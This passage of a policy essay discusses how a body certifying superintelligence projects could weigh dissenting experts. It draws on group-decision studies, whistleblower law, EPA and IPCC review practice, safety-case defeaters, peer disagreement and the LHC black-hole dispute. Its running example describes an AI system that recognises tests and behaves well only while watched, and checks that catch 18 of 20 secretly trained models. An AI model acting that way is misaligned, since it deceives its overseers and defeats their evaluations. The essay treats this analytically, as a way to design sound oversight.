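Nemeth thinks the difference lies in how listeners respond. Sincere dissenters put up with other people's irritation to defend a view, which suggests that the view may be worth reconsidering. Devil's advocates risk nothing and cannot be persuaded, because their job is to keep objecting. In a companion experiment from the same year, Nemeth's team found that listeners responded to a devil's advocate by thinking of more reasons for what they already believed. A panel could do the same and become more confident because its view seemed to have survived a challenge. However, the main experiment counted and rated proposed solutions, and did not show that groups with a sincere dissenter reached the correct decision more often.

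In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) used a task with a correct answer. They asked 135 three-person groups to choose among four job candidates, and members had to pool their information to see which was best. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong choice hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began in disagreement did significantly better, even when no member had started with the right choice, mainly because they discussed the case more intensively. A single dissenter helped as much as having all three members prefer different candidates.

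So the certifying body should appoint people who really disagree, and use a devil's advocate only when nobody on the panel does. A practical drawback of real dissenters is that they can change their minds. When Asch's ally joined the majority halfway through, subjects conformed about as often as those who never had an ally. The effect was smaller when the ally merely left the room. If A withdrew the objection in front of the whole panel, the four silent doubters might give up theirs too, even if A's reasons for withdrawing it did not apply to them. Collecting everyone's final judgment in writing before anyone announces a change would guard against this.

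### Pressures on AI laboratory staff

None of this helps an expert who fears what will happen outside the meeting. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Fortune, *Gambling with our lives*, 2026). He said that many executives and senior researchers phrase things in the press "to sound sensible", but "I hear the same people express fear privately" (Yeni Şafak, *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*).

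This is one person's account of private conversations, and he named nobody, so outsiders cannot check it. Some of his colleagues, however, agreed publicly about the danger. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Amodei has published his own alarming odds. At Anthropic, at least, some senior people evidently feel free to speak. They may not be typical, since the people most afraid to speak stay silent.

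Money is the most obvious pressure. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which could lose much of their value if a certifying body refused the company's main project. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon told Axios he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested (become his to keep). This makes him more credible than someone who had cashed in first, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety and was worried about where the race would lead.

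Contracts can pressure people to stay quiet even after they leave. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise in writing never to criticise the company, and had threatened to take away shares they had already earned if they refused. OpenAI apologised and said it would release former employees from the promise. But for years some of the best-informed critics had a financial reason to keep quiet, and outsiders did not know about the promise.

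Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so a researcher who angers one of them has perhaps four or five other employers to try, all of which have a similar interest in systems being certified as safe. Academics can more easily do without the industry's jobs, but many depend on the same companies for access to models and computing power.

These pressures mostly silence pessimists. Optimists face a different pressure in the AI safety community, where many people share funders, employers and friends. According to IBTimes Australia, Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, wrote that at Anthropic "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He meant it as evidence of danger, and it may be. But a junior researcher there who privately agrees with C would have to contradict their bosses to say so. Siegel's expulsion from a tobacco control list shows how a movement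 with a good cause can treat dissenters. I know of no study that measures this pressure among AI researchers, so it is a reasonable suspicion rather than a finding.

A certifying body could measure the pressure in both directions by putting the same question to all the safety staff at a laboratory, with a randomly chosen half answering under their names and the other half anonymously. If the anonymous answers were much more pessimistic, Coxon would be right about that laboratory. If they were more optimistic, the people holding back would be those who think like C.

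### What whistleblower law covers

Existing law protects some of these people in narrow circumstances. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can act on the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The act covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so Coxon, who worked on the early training of models, might not have qualified. It also gives no special protection to someone who warns the public directly, as he did.

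The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects many kinds of worker, including contractors and former employees, but only when they report that someone has broken the law. A panel member who privately puts the risk at 5%, when the company's safety case puts it at 0.1%, has no breach to report.

The law that set up a certifying body could fill these gaps. It could protect any honest answer to the body's questions, whether or not the answer alleged wrongdoing, and cancel any contract term that penalised such an answer. Employees protected from dismissal could still lose money if their vote made their shares lose their value, so the law could also require employers to buy panel members' shares for a fixed sum before the hearing began.

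## Answering every significant objection on the record

Even if panel members state their doubts candidly, the certifying body can ignore those doubts when it rules. To prevent this, the body could keep a public register of objections and answer in writing each one that might change the verdict. American regulators and the IPCC already have similar duties, and their experience shows what such a register can do and where it fails.

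### The duty to respond in American law

Before a US federal agency makes a rule, it usually has to publish a proposal and let anyone comment on it. The agency must then consider and respond to significant comments, as the Supreme Court said in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015).

In a 1977 case about pay television, a federal appeals court limited an agency's duty to answer comments to those that are relevant to the decision and would require a change in the rule if the agency accepted them. A certifying body could use almost the same test and treat as significant any objection that would change the verdict if it were correct. Under this test, the body couldn't skip an objection merely because most of the panel disbelieved it.

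The Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) shows what counts as answering an objection. To reduce ozone pollution that drifts across state borders, the EPA proposed replacing 23 states' plans with a single plan of its own. It set the pollution controls at the point where further spending would do little more to improve the air downwind. Commenters warned that the EPA might not have the legal right to reject every state's plan, and that it would have to redo its analysis if its own plan covered fewer states. The EPA responded by adding a clause that kept the plan in force for whichever states remained. Litigation then removed 12 of the 23 states, which accounted for over 70% of the emissions the EPA had planned to address.

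Five of the nine justices concluded that the challengers would probably win, and suspended the rule against them in the meantime. The EPA had noticed the objection, since it wrote a clause about it, but the majority wrote that "awareness is not itself an explanation". The clause did not explain why the same controls would still be worth their cost if the rule covered fewer states, though the majority accepted that there might be a good explanation. Judges in such a case may not replace the agency's judgment with their own, but they can reverse a rule because the agency failed to give its reasons.

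The EPA published a fuller explanation after the hearing, but the judges could not consider it because the Clean Air Act limits them to what was on the record when the agency issued the rule. Reviews of a certifying body's decisions should have the same limit, so that the body cannot vote first and look for its reasons afterwards.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, replied that nobody had properly raised the objection. Under the act, challengers can go to court only over points that someone raised with "reasonable specificity" during the comment period. She read one of the main comments as being about the order of the EPA's decisions, and others as being about differences between industrial plants, not states. The Driller's *Supreme Court Halts Enforcement of EPA's Good Neighbor Plan* quotes her on the "lack of 'significant,' specific comments raising this issue".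 She also thought the EPA's method appeared not to depend on the number of states. The majority called her reading of the comments hair-splitting and held that it was enough that the EPA had notice of the objection's substance.

Some commentators side with Barrett. Fortin, in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*, describes the basis of the ruling as "a single oblique reference" in a comment, and sees a court willing to overrule an agency on technical matters. *Ohio v. EPA and the Future of APA Arbitrariness Review*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, finds Barrett's opinion the more convincing, but does not say who was right without further study of the record.

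A certifying body would face the same problem. If it answered only precisely worded objections, it might miss a flaw that an outsider had only half described. If it had to answer vague remarks too, a court could overturn almost any verdict by finding one unanswered sentence among thousands. The body could avoid most of this problem by restating each objection in its own words and asking the objector to confirm the restatement before replying. The justices would have had much less to disagree about if the EPA had done this in 2022.

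The ruling came a year after the EPA issued its rule. If a developer could start work as soon as it had a certificate, a court might find too late that the certifying body had not answered a significant objection. The certificate should therefore take effect only once the time for challenging it has passed.

### How the IPCC answers its reviewers

The IPCC goes further and promises a written response to every comment on the first two drafts of a report, significant or not. People can register as reviewers by declaring their own expertise, and governments also review the second draft. The IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies with the final report. It received 206,478 comments on its Sixth Assessment, including 78,007 on the volume about physical science. At ten minutes each, they would take one person about 19 years of full-time work.

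The IPCC's published exchanges on the second draft of that volume vary in quality. Atiq Kainan Ahmed, a reviewer from Thailand, asked the authors to discuss how the Covid-19 pandemic related to climate change, and they added a section on its effects on emissions, air quality and climate. Rasmus Benestad, from Norway, complained that the draft had missed relevant studies and that "a clique of close colleagues" perhaps dominated the selection. The authors rejected his comment, explaining that their task was to assess the literature, not to cite all of it, and that reviewers could use the two review rounds to point out gaps. Their reply answers the complaint about missing studies but not the one about the clique.

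Reviewers for Luxembourg and Estonia both noticed gaps where results from the newest climate models should have been. They asked how anyone would review the missing text, since in the final round governments could comment only on the summary. Both got the same reply, word for word, that the data had not always been available and that peer-reviewed publications supported the comments on the models as far as possible. Like the EPA, the authors had noticed the problem but did not answer the question.

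Each chapter of an IPCC report has at least two review editors, who check that the authors consider every substantive comment properly and that the text reflects genuine controversies. The IPCC created the role in 1999, after critics accused it of corrupting peer review in its second assessment. *Peer Review* (2022), a book chapter by one of the Sixth Assessment's lead authors, calls the charge untrue but says the dispute drew attention to the lack of a clear way to close a review under the IPCC's rules. One of that author's review editors was exceptionally diligent and two were less so. They had to judge thousands of comments on a 100,000-word chapter while doing their normal jobs. IPCC staff later made the chapter teams answer any comments they had missed, but such a check can only show that a reply exists.

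### Where the IPCC's reviews are weak

Reviewers tend to lose energy as they read. Palutikof, Boulter and colleagues (2022) report in *Enhancing the review process in global environmental assessments* that 35% of comments in the fourth and fifth assessments were on the first quarter of a chapter and only 18% on the last. The pattern persisted when they left out the summaries at the start of chapters. Controversial topics drew far more attention than their place in the report justified. In one draft chapter, a page and a half on geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) drew 53 comments, compared with an average of about ten a page.

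Palutikof and colleagues acknowledge that a passage may draw few comments because it is good. But a fatal flaw in a safety case could easily be in a late appendix on monitoring software that nobody read. The certifying body should therefore assign reviewers to every part and have them sign for it even if they find nothing wrong, so that when a part draws no objections, the body at least knows someone reviewed it.

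Authors may also favour some objectors over others. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, studied 3,646 government comments on the summary of the Sixth Assessment's volume on cutting emissions. They compared comments on the same passage and allowed for some countries doing better overall. The estimated chance that a passage's authors would change the text was 43% if none of them worked in the commenting country and 63% if about a third did.

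Crippa and Bayer attribute this to career incentives, such as research funding and appointments at home, and not to direct government pressure. But when they showed invented comments labelled with different countries to 167 IPCC authors, academics did not favour comments from their own country. The experiment was too small to settle the matter. The original comments came from the final government round, which the IPCC's promise of written replies does not cover, so the original finding doesn't show that the published replies are biased.

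Still, a certifying body should take the possibility seriously, because a panel member might have to answer an objection from a company that could one day employ them. The body could assign the reply to someone without such ties and remove names from objections that consist of arguments. Removing names would also help unknown critics. *Peer Review* suggests that chapter teams may give more weight to comments from senior scientists, although reviewers with no scientific affiliation occasionally found significant errors.

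### Defeaters in a safety case

Safety engineers can record objections inside the safety case itself. They call a reason to doubt part of the argument a defeater, a term from philosophy. Suppose a developer claims that its system will not deceive the people supervising it, citing 10,000 tests in which the system behaved honestly. A critic who produces an example of deception has a rebutting defeater, because it contradicts the claim. Evidence that the testers mislabelled their results would be an undermining defeater, because it casts doubt on the evidence for the claim.

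A's objection, that the system might recognise tests, is an undercutting defeater because A can accept every test result and still deny that the results support the claim. Knowing the type of objection helps the developer choose a reply. Running another 10,000 correctly labelled tests would address the mislabelling but not A's objection, since the system might recognise those tests too.

The developer can close a defeater by producing evidence against it, changing the design or making a more modest claim. Critics can then raise defeaters against that response. Engineers record whatever they cannot eliminate as residual doubt, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. The number of closed defeaters is a poor measure of safety, because a developer could close 99 out of 100 and leave open the one that identifies a catastrophic flaw. The list also can't include an objection nobody has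 thought of.

Engineers can also leave defeaters open. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. It had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the contractor had left many of the hazards open or unclassified when it handed the work over. To avoid this, a certifying body should not certify a system as safe while any significant entry is open, unless named people have accepted the remaining doubt in writing. Members could still overrule A, but they would have to say so.

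### A register entry for A's objection

Suppose an outside team uses twenty secretly trained models to run the experiment A asked for, and the developer's checks catch eighteen of them. The entry for A's objection might then look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objection | A system that recognises tests could behave well during them and dangerously afterwards |
| Claim attacked | Good behaviour in tests shows that the system will behave well in use |
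| If the objection is correct | The risk is far above the majority's 0.1%, and the verdict would change |
| Evidence that would settle it | Checks that reliably catch models secretly trained to behave this way |
| Reply | The developer's checks caught 18 of 20 such models |
| Residual doubt | The checks missed two models, and may work less well on a far more capable system |
| Status | Partly answered; A maintains the objection and the estimate of 30% |
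| Signed | A, for the wording of the objection; the developer's head of safety, for the reply; a review editor, for its relevance; the seventeen majority members, for accepting the residual doubt |

A signs the wording of the objection so that nobody can answer a weaker version of it. The seventeen sign as individuals because each of them has to explain why two missed models are compatible with a risk of 0.1%.

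The word "reliably" needs a number, preferably one that A and the developer agree on before the experiment. If the checks miss two models in twenty, the true miss rate could be as high as 28% at the usual 95% confidence level. Even if they miss none of the twenty, the rate could still be as high as 14%. To rule out a rate above 1%, the checks would have to catch about 300 models without a miss. Even then, the evidence would cover only models like those in the experiment.

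C's objection also needs an entry. It is significant because, if C is right that the conditions are needless, the body should drop them, which would change the verdict. C has not yet given any reasons, so the body can reply briefly by setting out the danger that each condition addresses and asking C which step of the reasoning is wrong.

### Stock answers, floods and delay

A duty to answer everything encourages stock answers. *Peer Review* describes how IPCC authors deflected criticism by replying that they were not allowed to prescribe policy, and its author admits to having sometimes done the same. In the review of a 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, many commenters were uneasy that the draft presented burning plant matter and capturing the carbon as a viable way to remove carbon dioxide on a huge scale. The authors deflected the criticism, and the final report kept what *Peer Review*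 calls a misleading framing. Criticism of a whole approach is easy to deflect because an author can't address it by correcting a single paragraph.

The body can repeat an answer when the objection is the same. The reply to Luxembourg and Estonia was inadequate because it didn't address their question. Review editors should be able to reject any reply that doesn't address the disputed claim, and objectors should have one chance to explain why a reply fails. The body could choose review editors from outside the majority and pay them, since the IPCC's experience suggests that volunteers will struggle with the volume.

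Floods of comments are a problem even without modern AI. The US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including over 7.7 million from one college student. Someone doing this now could use a language model to word each comment differently, so software that looks for identical wording would miss most of them.

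The body could group comments by argument and answer each argument once. A million letters making the same point would then produce one entry and add little but sorting work. But an unusual objection may end up under a familiar heading. The justices in the *Ohio* case, for example, disagreed over whether a comment about redoing the analysis concerned the number of states or merely the order of decisions. The body could let objectors challenge where it had put their comments, and have people reread a random sample from each group. It might use AI for the first sort, but not a model from the developer whose project is under review.

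A materiality test, which reserves full replies for significant objections, would reduce the work further. But the body would have to consider small objections together as well as separately. Suppose governments will tolerate a risk of up to 1%, the majority estimates the risk at 0.1%, and five unrelated objections would each add 0.2 percentage points if correct. None alone would change the verdict, but all five together would raise the risk to 1.1%. The body should also publish the objections it considers immaterial, with a sentence explaining each decision, so that outsiders can spot mistakes.

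An opponent with no good arguments left could still delay a project by raising new objections indefinitely. The delay could become a false refusal even if no one decided to refuse. The Clean Air Act requires people to object during the comment period, but lets them ask the agency to reconsider if their grounds arise later. A certifying body could also set a closing date, but it should be less strict about late objections. A fatal flaw found the day after the deadline, in documents that had been public for months, is just as dangerous as one found in time. The body should therefore reopen the register for any late objection that a review editor considers significant and not already answered, whether or not the evidence is new.

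The deadline for objections should run from the day the developer publishes the complete safety case. IPCC reviewers get eight weeks for a first draft, and the reviewers from Luxembourg and Estonia had to use part of a later round to ask about text that did not yet exist. If the deadline ran from an earlier date, a developer could publish the easy parts first and add the difficult ones when it was too late to object.

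## Weighing a lone expert's argument against the majority

The register entry for A's objection ends without agreement. In an experiment, the developer's checks missed two of twenty secretly trained models. Afterwards, A still put the risk at 30% and the seventeen still put it at 0.1%. The certifying body has to decide how much weight to give A's argument when seventeen able people have considered it and remain unconvinced.

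### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which the two people who disagree are epistemic peers, meaning that they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In an example from David Christensen, friends at a restaurant agree to add a 20% tip and split the bill evenly. One works out that each person owes $43, and another, who is just as good at mental arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, discusses a similar case in which two spectators at a race think they saw different horses win, and notes that many people find it obvious that both should suspend judgment.

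Christensen and Adam Elga are among the best-known conciliationists, philosophers who think that disagreeing peers should move towards each other. On the strictest version, the equal weight view, people should give a peer's opinion as much weight as their own. Christensen adds that they should judge an opponent's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute. The seventeen therefore can't cite A's 30% as proof that A is a poor judge of risk.

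If one member of the majority met only A and regarded A as a peer, splitting the difference would move them both to about 15%. But A faces seventeen people who agree with one another, so on this view A should move much further than any of them.

Elga's advice applies only to people who have reason to regard each other as peers. Two people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many connected questions, so neither has much reason to think the other equally reliable. B and the seventeen are in a similar position, because they disagree about whether any test or control could make such a system safe.

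Kelly objects that the equal weight view makes it too easy to be reasonable. If two people both misread the evidence and then average their opinions, their new opinion is rational on this view, whatever the evidence supports. Someone who judged the evidence correctly also gets no more credit than someone who didn't. On Kelly's own total evidence view, what people should believe depends on the evidence itself as well as on who believes what. If A's argument is sound, the seventeen should move further toward A's position than they would on a head count alone, and A may not need to move much.

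Kelly's view is hard to follow in practice, since A and the seventeen all think they have read the evidence correctly. Under conciliation, A might move to 2% out of respect for the others before anyone has finished checking the argument, and the panel would then lose a sign that something may be wrong. The body could reduce both problems by asking each member for two figures, one based only on their own reading of the evidence and one that also allows for their colleagues' opinions. A's first figure would stay at 30% however far the second fell.

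### How an outsider can choose between experts

The officials who make the ruling may not be AI experts, in which case they are not peers of the experts on either side. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between rival experts: the arguments on each side, the number of other experts who agree, others' assessments of the rivals' competence (including credentials), the rivals' interests and biases, and their track records.

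Laypeople who can't follow an argument may still notice that one side answers every rebuttal while the other keeps repeating itself. But a quick debater can sound convincing and be wrong. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that it is extremely unpromising for laypeople to try to settle the issue themselves, because experts' training gives them such an advantage. Officials could use the exchange to check that the dissenter has received an answer to each point, and ask specialists from outside the panel whether the answers are correct.

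A track record is easier for a layperson to use. Someone who can't predict an eclipse can still check whether an astronomer's prediction came true. Nobody has a record of judging superintelligence projects, but the body could ask its experts to predict smaller things. Before the experiment, each expert could have written down how many of the twenty models the checks would catch. If A had said eighteen and most of the majority twenty, A would have gained some credibility on this subject, though a single result could be luck.

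Goldman is wary of siding with the majority just because more experts hold its view. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, true or false, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that the principle behind Goldman's case is not generally true. For example, a follower who chose the guru carefully from many candidates gives an outsider some evidence that the guru is reliable. Most experts are neither blind followers nor fully independent, so an outsider needs some idea of how much evidence each additional expert adds.

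### Why seventeen experts may count as two

Suppose that n equally skilled experts estimate the same quantity. Their errors are typically the same size, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho). The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. If σ² is the variance of one expert's error, a measure of how large it tends to be, the variance of the error in the group's average is:

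σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For a group of m experts whose errors are unrelated, it is simply σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the number of independent experts who would be as informative as the correlated group:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Effective number of the seventeen |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
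| 0.9 | 1.1 |

Recruiting more experts of the same kind hardly helps. A group's effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between its members, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand experts would count as slightly fewer than two independent ones.

Experts who rely on the same things tend to make correlated errors. The seventeen have all read the developer's test results, so a fault in the tests would mislead all of them in the same direction. They probably also attended similar courses, use similar software and read the same papers, and some may share an employer. Panel members who discuss the case can pass errors to one another. If a body picks members for their mainstream views, their errors are correlated even before they meet.

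Sometimes a whole field shares a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) mentions that for more than 30 years biologists thought humans had 48 chromosomes, when they have 46. It also describes Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Their model had left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, so a second physicist using the same model would not have caught the error.

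The formula assumes that all the experts are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated. Nobody knows the value of ρ for AI experts or can calculate it without a record of their past errors on similar questions. A low effective number also doesn't make A right, because seventeen people who count as 1.9 still count as more than one person. The same reduction applies to pessimists. If ten people who share B's view joined the panel, and their errors also had a correlation of 0.5, the eleven of them would count as about 1.8.

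The body can still look for correlation by asking each of the seventeen which evidence their 0.1% depends on most. If fifteen cite the developer's tests, A's objection to relying on tests applies to all fifteen estimates. If some would keep the same estimate without the tests, perhaps because they trust the physical controls around the system, their agreement should carry more weight.

### Splitting the risk by whether A is right

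Ord and colleagues start from a simple observation about safety reports. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The argument might be flawed, and a reader has to allow for that. Applied to a dissenter, their formula becomes:

total risk = (risk if A is wrong × chance A is wrong) + (risk if A is right × chance A is right)

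Because the lone expert is either right or wrong, the body can calculate the total risk by weighting the risk in each case by the probability of that case. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the majority is right and 30% if the expert is right. If the body thinks there is a 5% chance that the expert is right, the total risk is 0.1% × 95% + 30% × 5%, or about 1.6%. That is sixteen times the majority's estimate, even though the body thinks the expert is very probably wrong.

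Now suppose governments will accept a total risk of no more than 0.2%. If q is the chance that A is right, the total risk is 0.1% × (1 − q) + 30% × q. For this to be below 0.2%, 29.9% × q has to be below 0.1%, so q has to be below about 0.33%, or one in 300.

| Chance that A is right | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.13% |
| 0.33% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 6.1% |

The majority needs a strong case to be that sure a competent critic is wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. They treat this rate as a lower limit on serious flaws, since many flaws never lead to a retraction. A's objection is only one of many possible flaws in the safety case, so the chance that it is right could be lower than the chance that the case has any flaw.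 But a qualified person has identified it and an experiment has only partly answered it, so a majority that puts the chance that A is right below one in 300 should be able to explain why.

The panel's figures are also ambiguous. The seventeen may mean that the risk is 0.1% if the safety case is sound, in which case the body still has to add the risk from its being unsound. Or their 0.1% may already allow for the possibility that A is right. If so, and if they accept that the risk would then be 30%, they must think A has at most a one in 300 chance of being right, and less if the project has any other risks. Likewise, A's 30% could be the risk if the argument is correct, or A's overall estimate after allowing for doubts about it. The body should ask every expert how likely A's argument is to be correct, and what the risk would be if it is and if it isn't.

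The table is useful even to a body that can't settle on a probability that A is right, because it shows how confident the body would have to be before it could dismiss A. A critic might object that nobody can measure this probability, so the result is only a guess. But *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how seriously to take warnings of disaster, argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities from experts' qualitative judgments. Refusing to use them is still a choice when doing nothing is one of the options.

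Another objection is that doubt about an argument could just as well lower the estimated risk as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree that this is true in general. But when the original estimate is very close to zero, it can hardly go lower, so almost any alternative raises the overall estimate.

The formula could also seem to prohibit everything, since someone can always name a disaster. Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way for this to destroy the world, so dropping the pencil seems no more likely to do so than not dropping it, and the two imaginary risks cancel out. In a harder version of the problem, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, someone claims stakes so enormous that even a tiny probability seems decisive. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

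That reply depends on how the body gets its probabilities. If it simply used the dissenter's number, a dissenter could roughly triple the effect of the same argument by saying 95% instead of 30%. The body should therefore ask its own experts what would probably happen if the objection were correct.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Physicists faced a dispute of this kind when CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built the Large Hadron Collider, which makes protons collide at higher energies than any earlier accelerator. In 2001 two groups of physicists predicted that the collider might produce about one microscopic black hole every second if space has hidden extra dimensions. CERN's 2003 safety study accepted that this could happen but concluded that the black holes posed no conceivable risk, because they would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation.

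Most physicists believed in Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed it. In 2004 William Unruh, who had helped to establish the theory, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that it "remains an open question" whether real black holes emit it. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal scholar's critical history of the dispute, reports that Unruh later said critics of the collider had missed his point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. The safety case still depended on a single theory. Ord and colleagues found no theoretical paper that treated the black holes as a hazard, mainly because all the papers assumed the black holes would evaporate. The papers' agreement was weak evidence of safety, since they shared that assumption.

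Otto Rössler, a pioneer of chaos theory who had trained in immunology, calculated that black holes from the collider might destroy the Earth in just over five years. Two journals rejected his work. CERN never answered him formally but arranged for Hermann Nicolai, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics, to comment. Nicolai found "an elementary misunderstanding of the theory of general relativity". Physicists can describe the same region of space with different coordinates, but the physical result can't depend on the choice. Rössler had treated the distance in one description as the true distance. KET's *Der LHC ist sicher* (2008), a statement from German particle physicists, added that experiments had refuted part of his interpretation in 1915.

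Rössler had predicted that physicists would take years to consider the idea because its supporters lacked credentials in the field. But Nicolai objected to a step in the argument, and any specialist in relativity could check his objection. It would have been just as damaging if Rössler had been a famous particle physicist.

The main reply to the wider worry came from Steven Giddings, one of the physicists who had predicted the black holes, and Michelangelo Mangano of CERN. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), they thought it exceedingly improbable that black holes would fail to evaporate, but assumed for the sake of argument that they would and worked out what would happen next.

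They found that the answer depended on the size of the hidden dimensions. If these were small enough, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before it did any harm. If they were larger, it might consume the Earth within tens of thousands of years or less.

To rule out the dangerous cases, Giddings and Mangano turned to cosmic rays, particles from space that have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, some with more energy than the collider can produce. The Earth's survival of these collisions, the familiar argument for safety, didn't settle the question. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast, and if it had no electric charge, it could pass straight through the planet. But the collider's beams meet head-on, so some of its black holes might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them.

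White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes. In every scenario that threatened the Earth within the Sun's lifetime, cosmic rays would have created black holes in white dwarfs, and these would have destroyed the stars in much less than a billion years. Astronomers can see white dwarfs older than that. Where Giddings and Mangano were unsure of a number, they assumed the worst case, in which black holes grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside a star.

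In August 2008 the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga challenged their conclusion in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (Plaga 2008). He praised their paper but made two objections. The first used a published model in which small black holes radiate only weakly. One of these might grow to about a kilogram and then release energy equivalent to 12 megatons of TNT every second. A white dwarf could contain such a black hole without visible damage, so the survival of white dwarfs would not rule it out. He also objected that Giddings and Mangano had considered only black holes above a certain mass. Physicists couldn't reliably predict how lighter ones would behave, and these might escape from white dwarfs.

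Plaga suggested that CERN raise the collider's energy in small steps, record more of the collisions, and stop the machine to investigate if black holes appeared. He didn't ask CERN to abandon the collider.

Giddings and Mangano replied within three weeks with *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, which put the power output at about a ten-millionth of a watt, some 10²³ times less than Plaga's figure. They traced the difference to Plaga's use of a formula linking a black hole's mass to its size, which holds in ordinary four-dimensional spacetime but not at the sizes he was considering. They also pointed out that his scenario assumed unusually weak radiation but ended with radiation far stronger than the standard theory predicts.

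Plaga replied that they had criticised something he hadn't done, because he had used a different formula, taken from the model itself. He also pointed out that they had not addressed his second objection. According to Scientific American's *Worries about LHC black hole resurface*, Roberto Casadio, who had helped create the model, calculated with colleagues in 2009 that its black holes might survive for seconds but would decay before growing to a catastrophic size. Plaga answered that this was true only if the extra dimension was smaller than a certain size, and that experiments had not ruled out slightly larger ones.

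The case for safety was convincing mainly because critics did not have to accept the disputed point. Someone who doubted Hawking radiation could still accept the evidence from white dwarfs. Ord and colleagues commend Giddings and Mangano for using a sequence of arguments, each partly guarding against the failure of the one before. The black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, and then the Earth and the Sun would have stopped the ones made by cosmic rays, with no visible harm. If they neither evaporate nor keep a charge, the survival of old white dwarfs limits the danger.

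CERN's official statements were less careful than Giddings and Mangano's paper, which had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The official safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), relied on their work but said that the black holes "present no conceivable danger". According to *The Black Hole Case*, CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then endorsed the report and said that it excluded any possibility of danger. Nobody had found new evidence between these statements. Mangano was one of the report's five authors, so the report was hardly an independent check on his paper. CERN's *Safety of the LHC* describes the policy committee as a group of external scientists, but the committee's approval added little if its members relied on the same analysis.

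Mangano once spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The chance of a mistake in the argument is far larger than that. Ord and colleagues supposed that the world would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and that the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed must then be below 0.15%. They thought it bold to assume so low a figure without further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word. Many unlikely things must all be true before a black hole becomes dangerous, which gives some support for a low figure, but the safety report contains no estimate of it.

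The collider has since run for years at close to its design energy, and Rössler's five years have passed. This counts against his claim and against Plaga's scenario of a sudden explosion. It is almost no evidence about black holes that would need thousands of years to grow. The main evidence about those is still the old stars.

The developer in the example could copy the most persuasive part of this reply. It could suppose that A is right that the system can recognise tests, and try to show that the controls would still contain it. But superintelligences don't occur in nature, so AI developers have no record comparable to the billions of years of evidence from white dwarfs to show that the worst case doesn't happen.

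### Kelsey, Duesberg and the missing success rate

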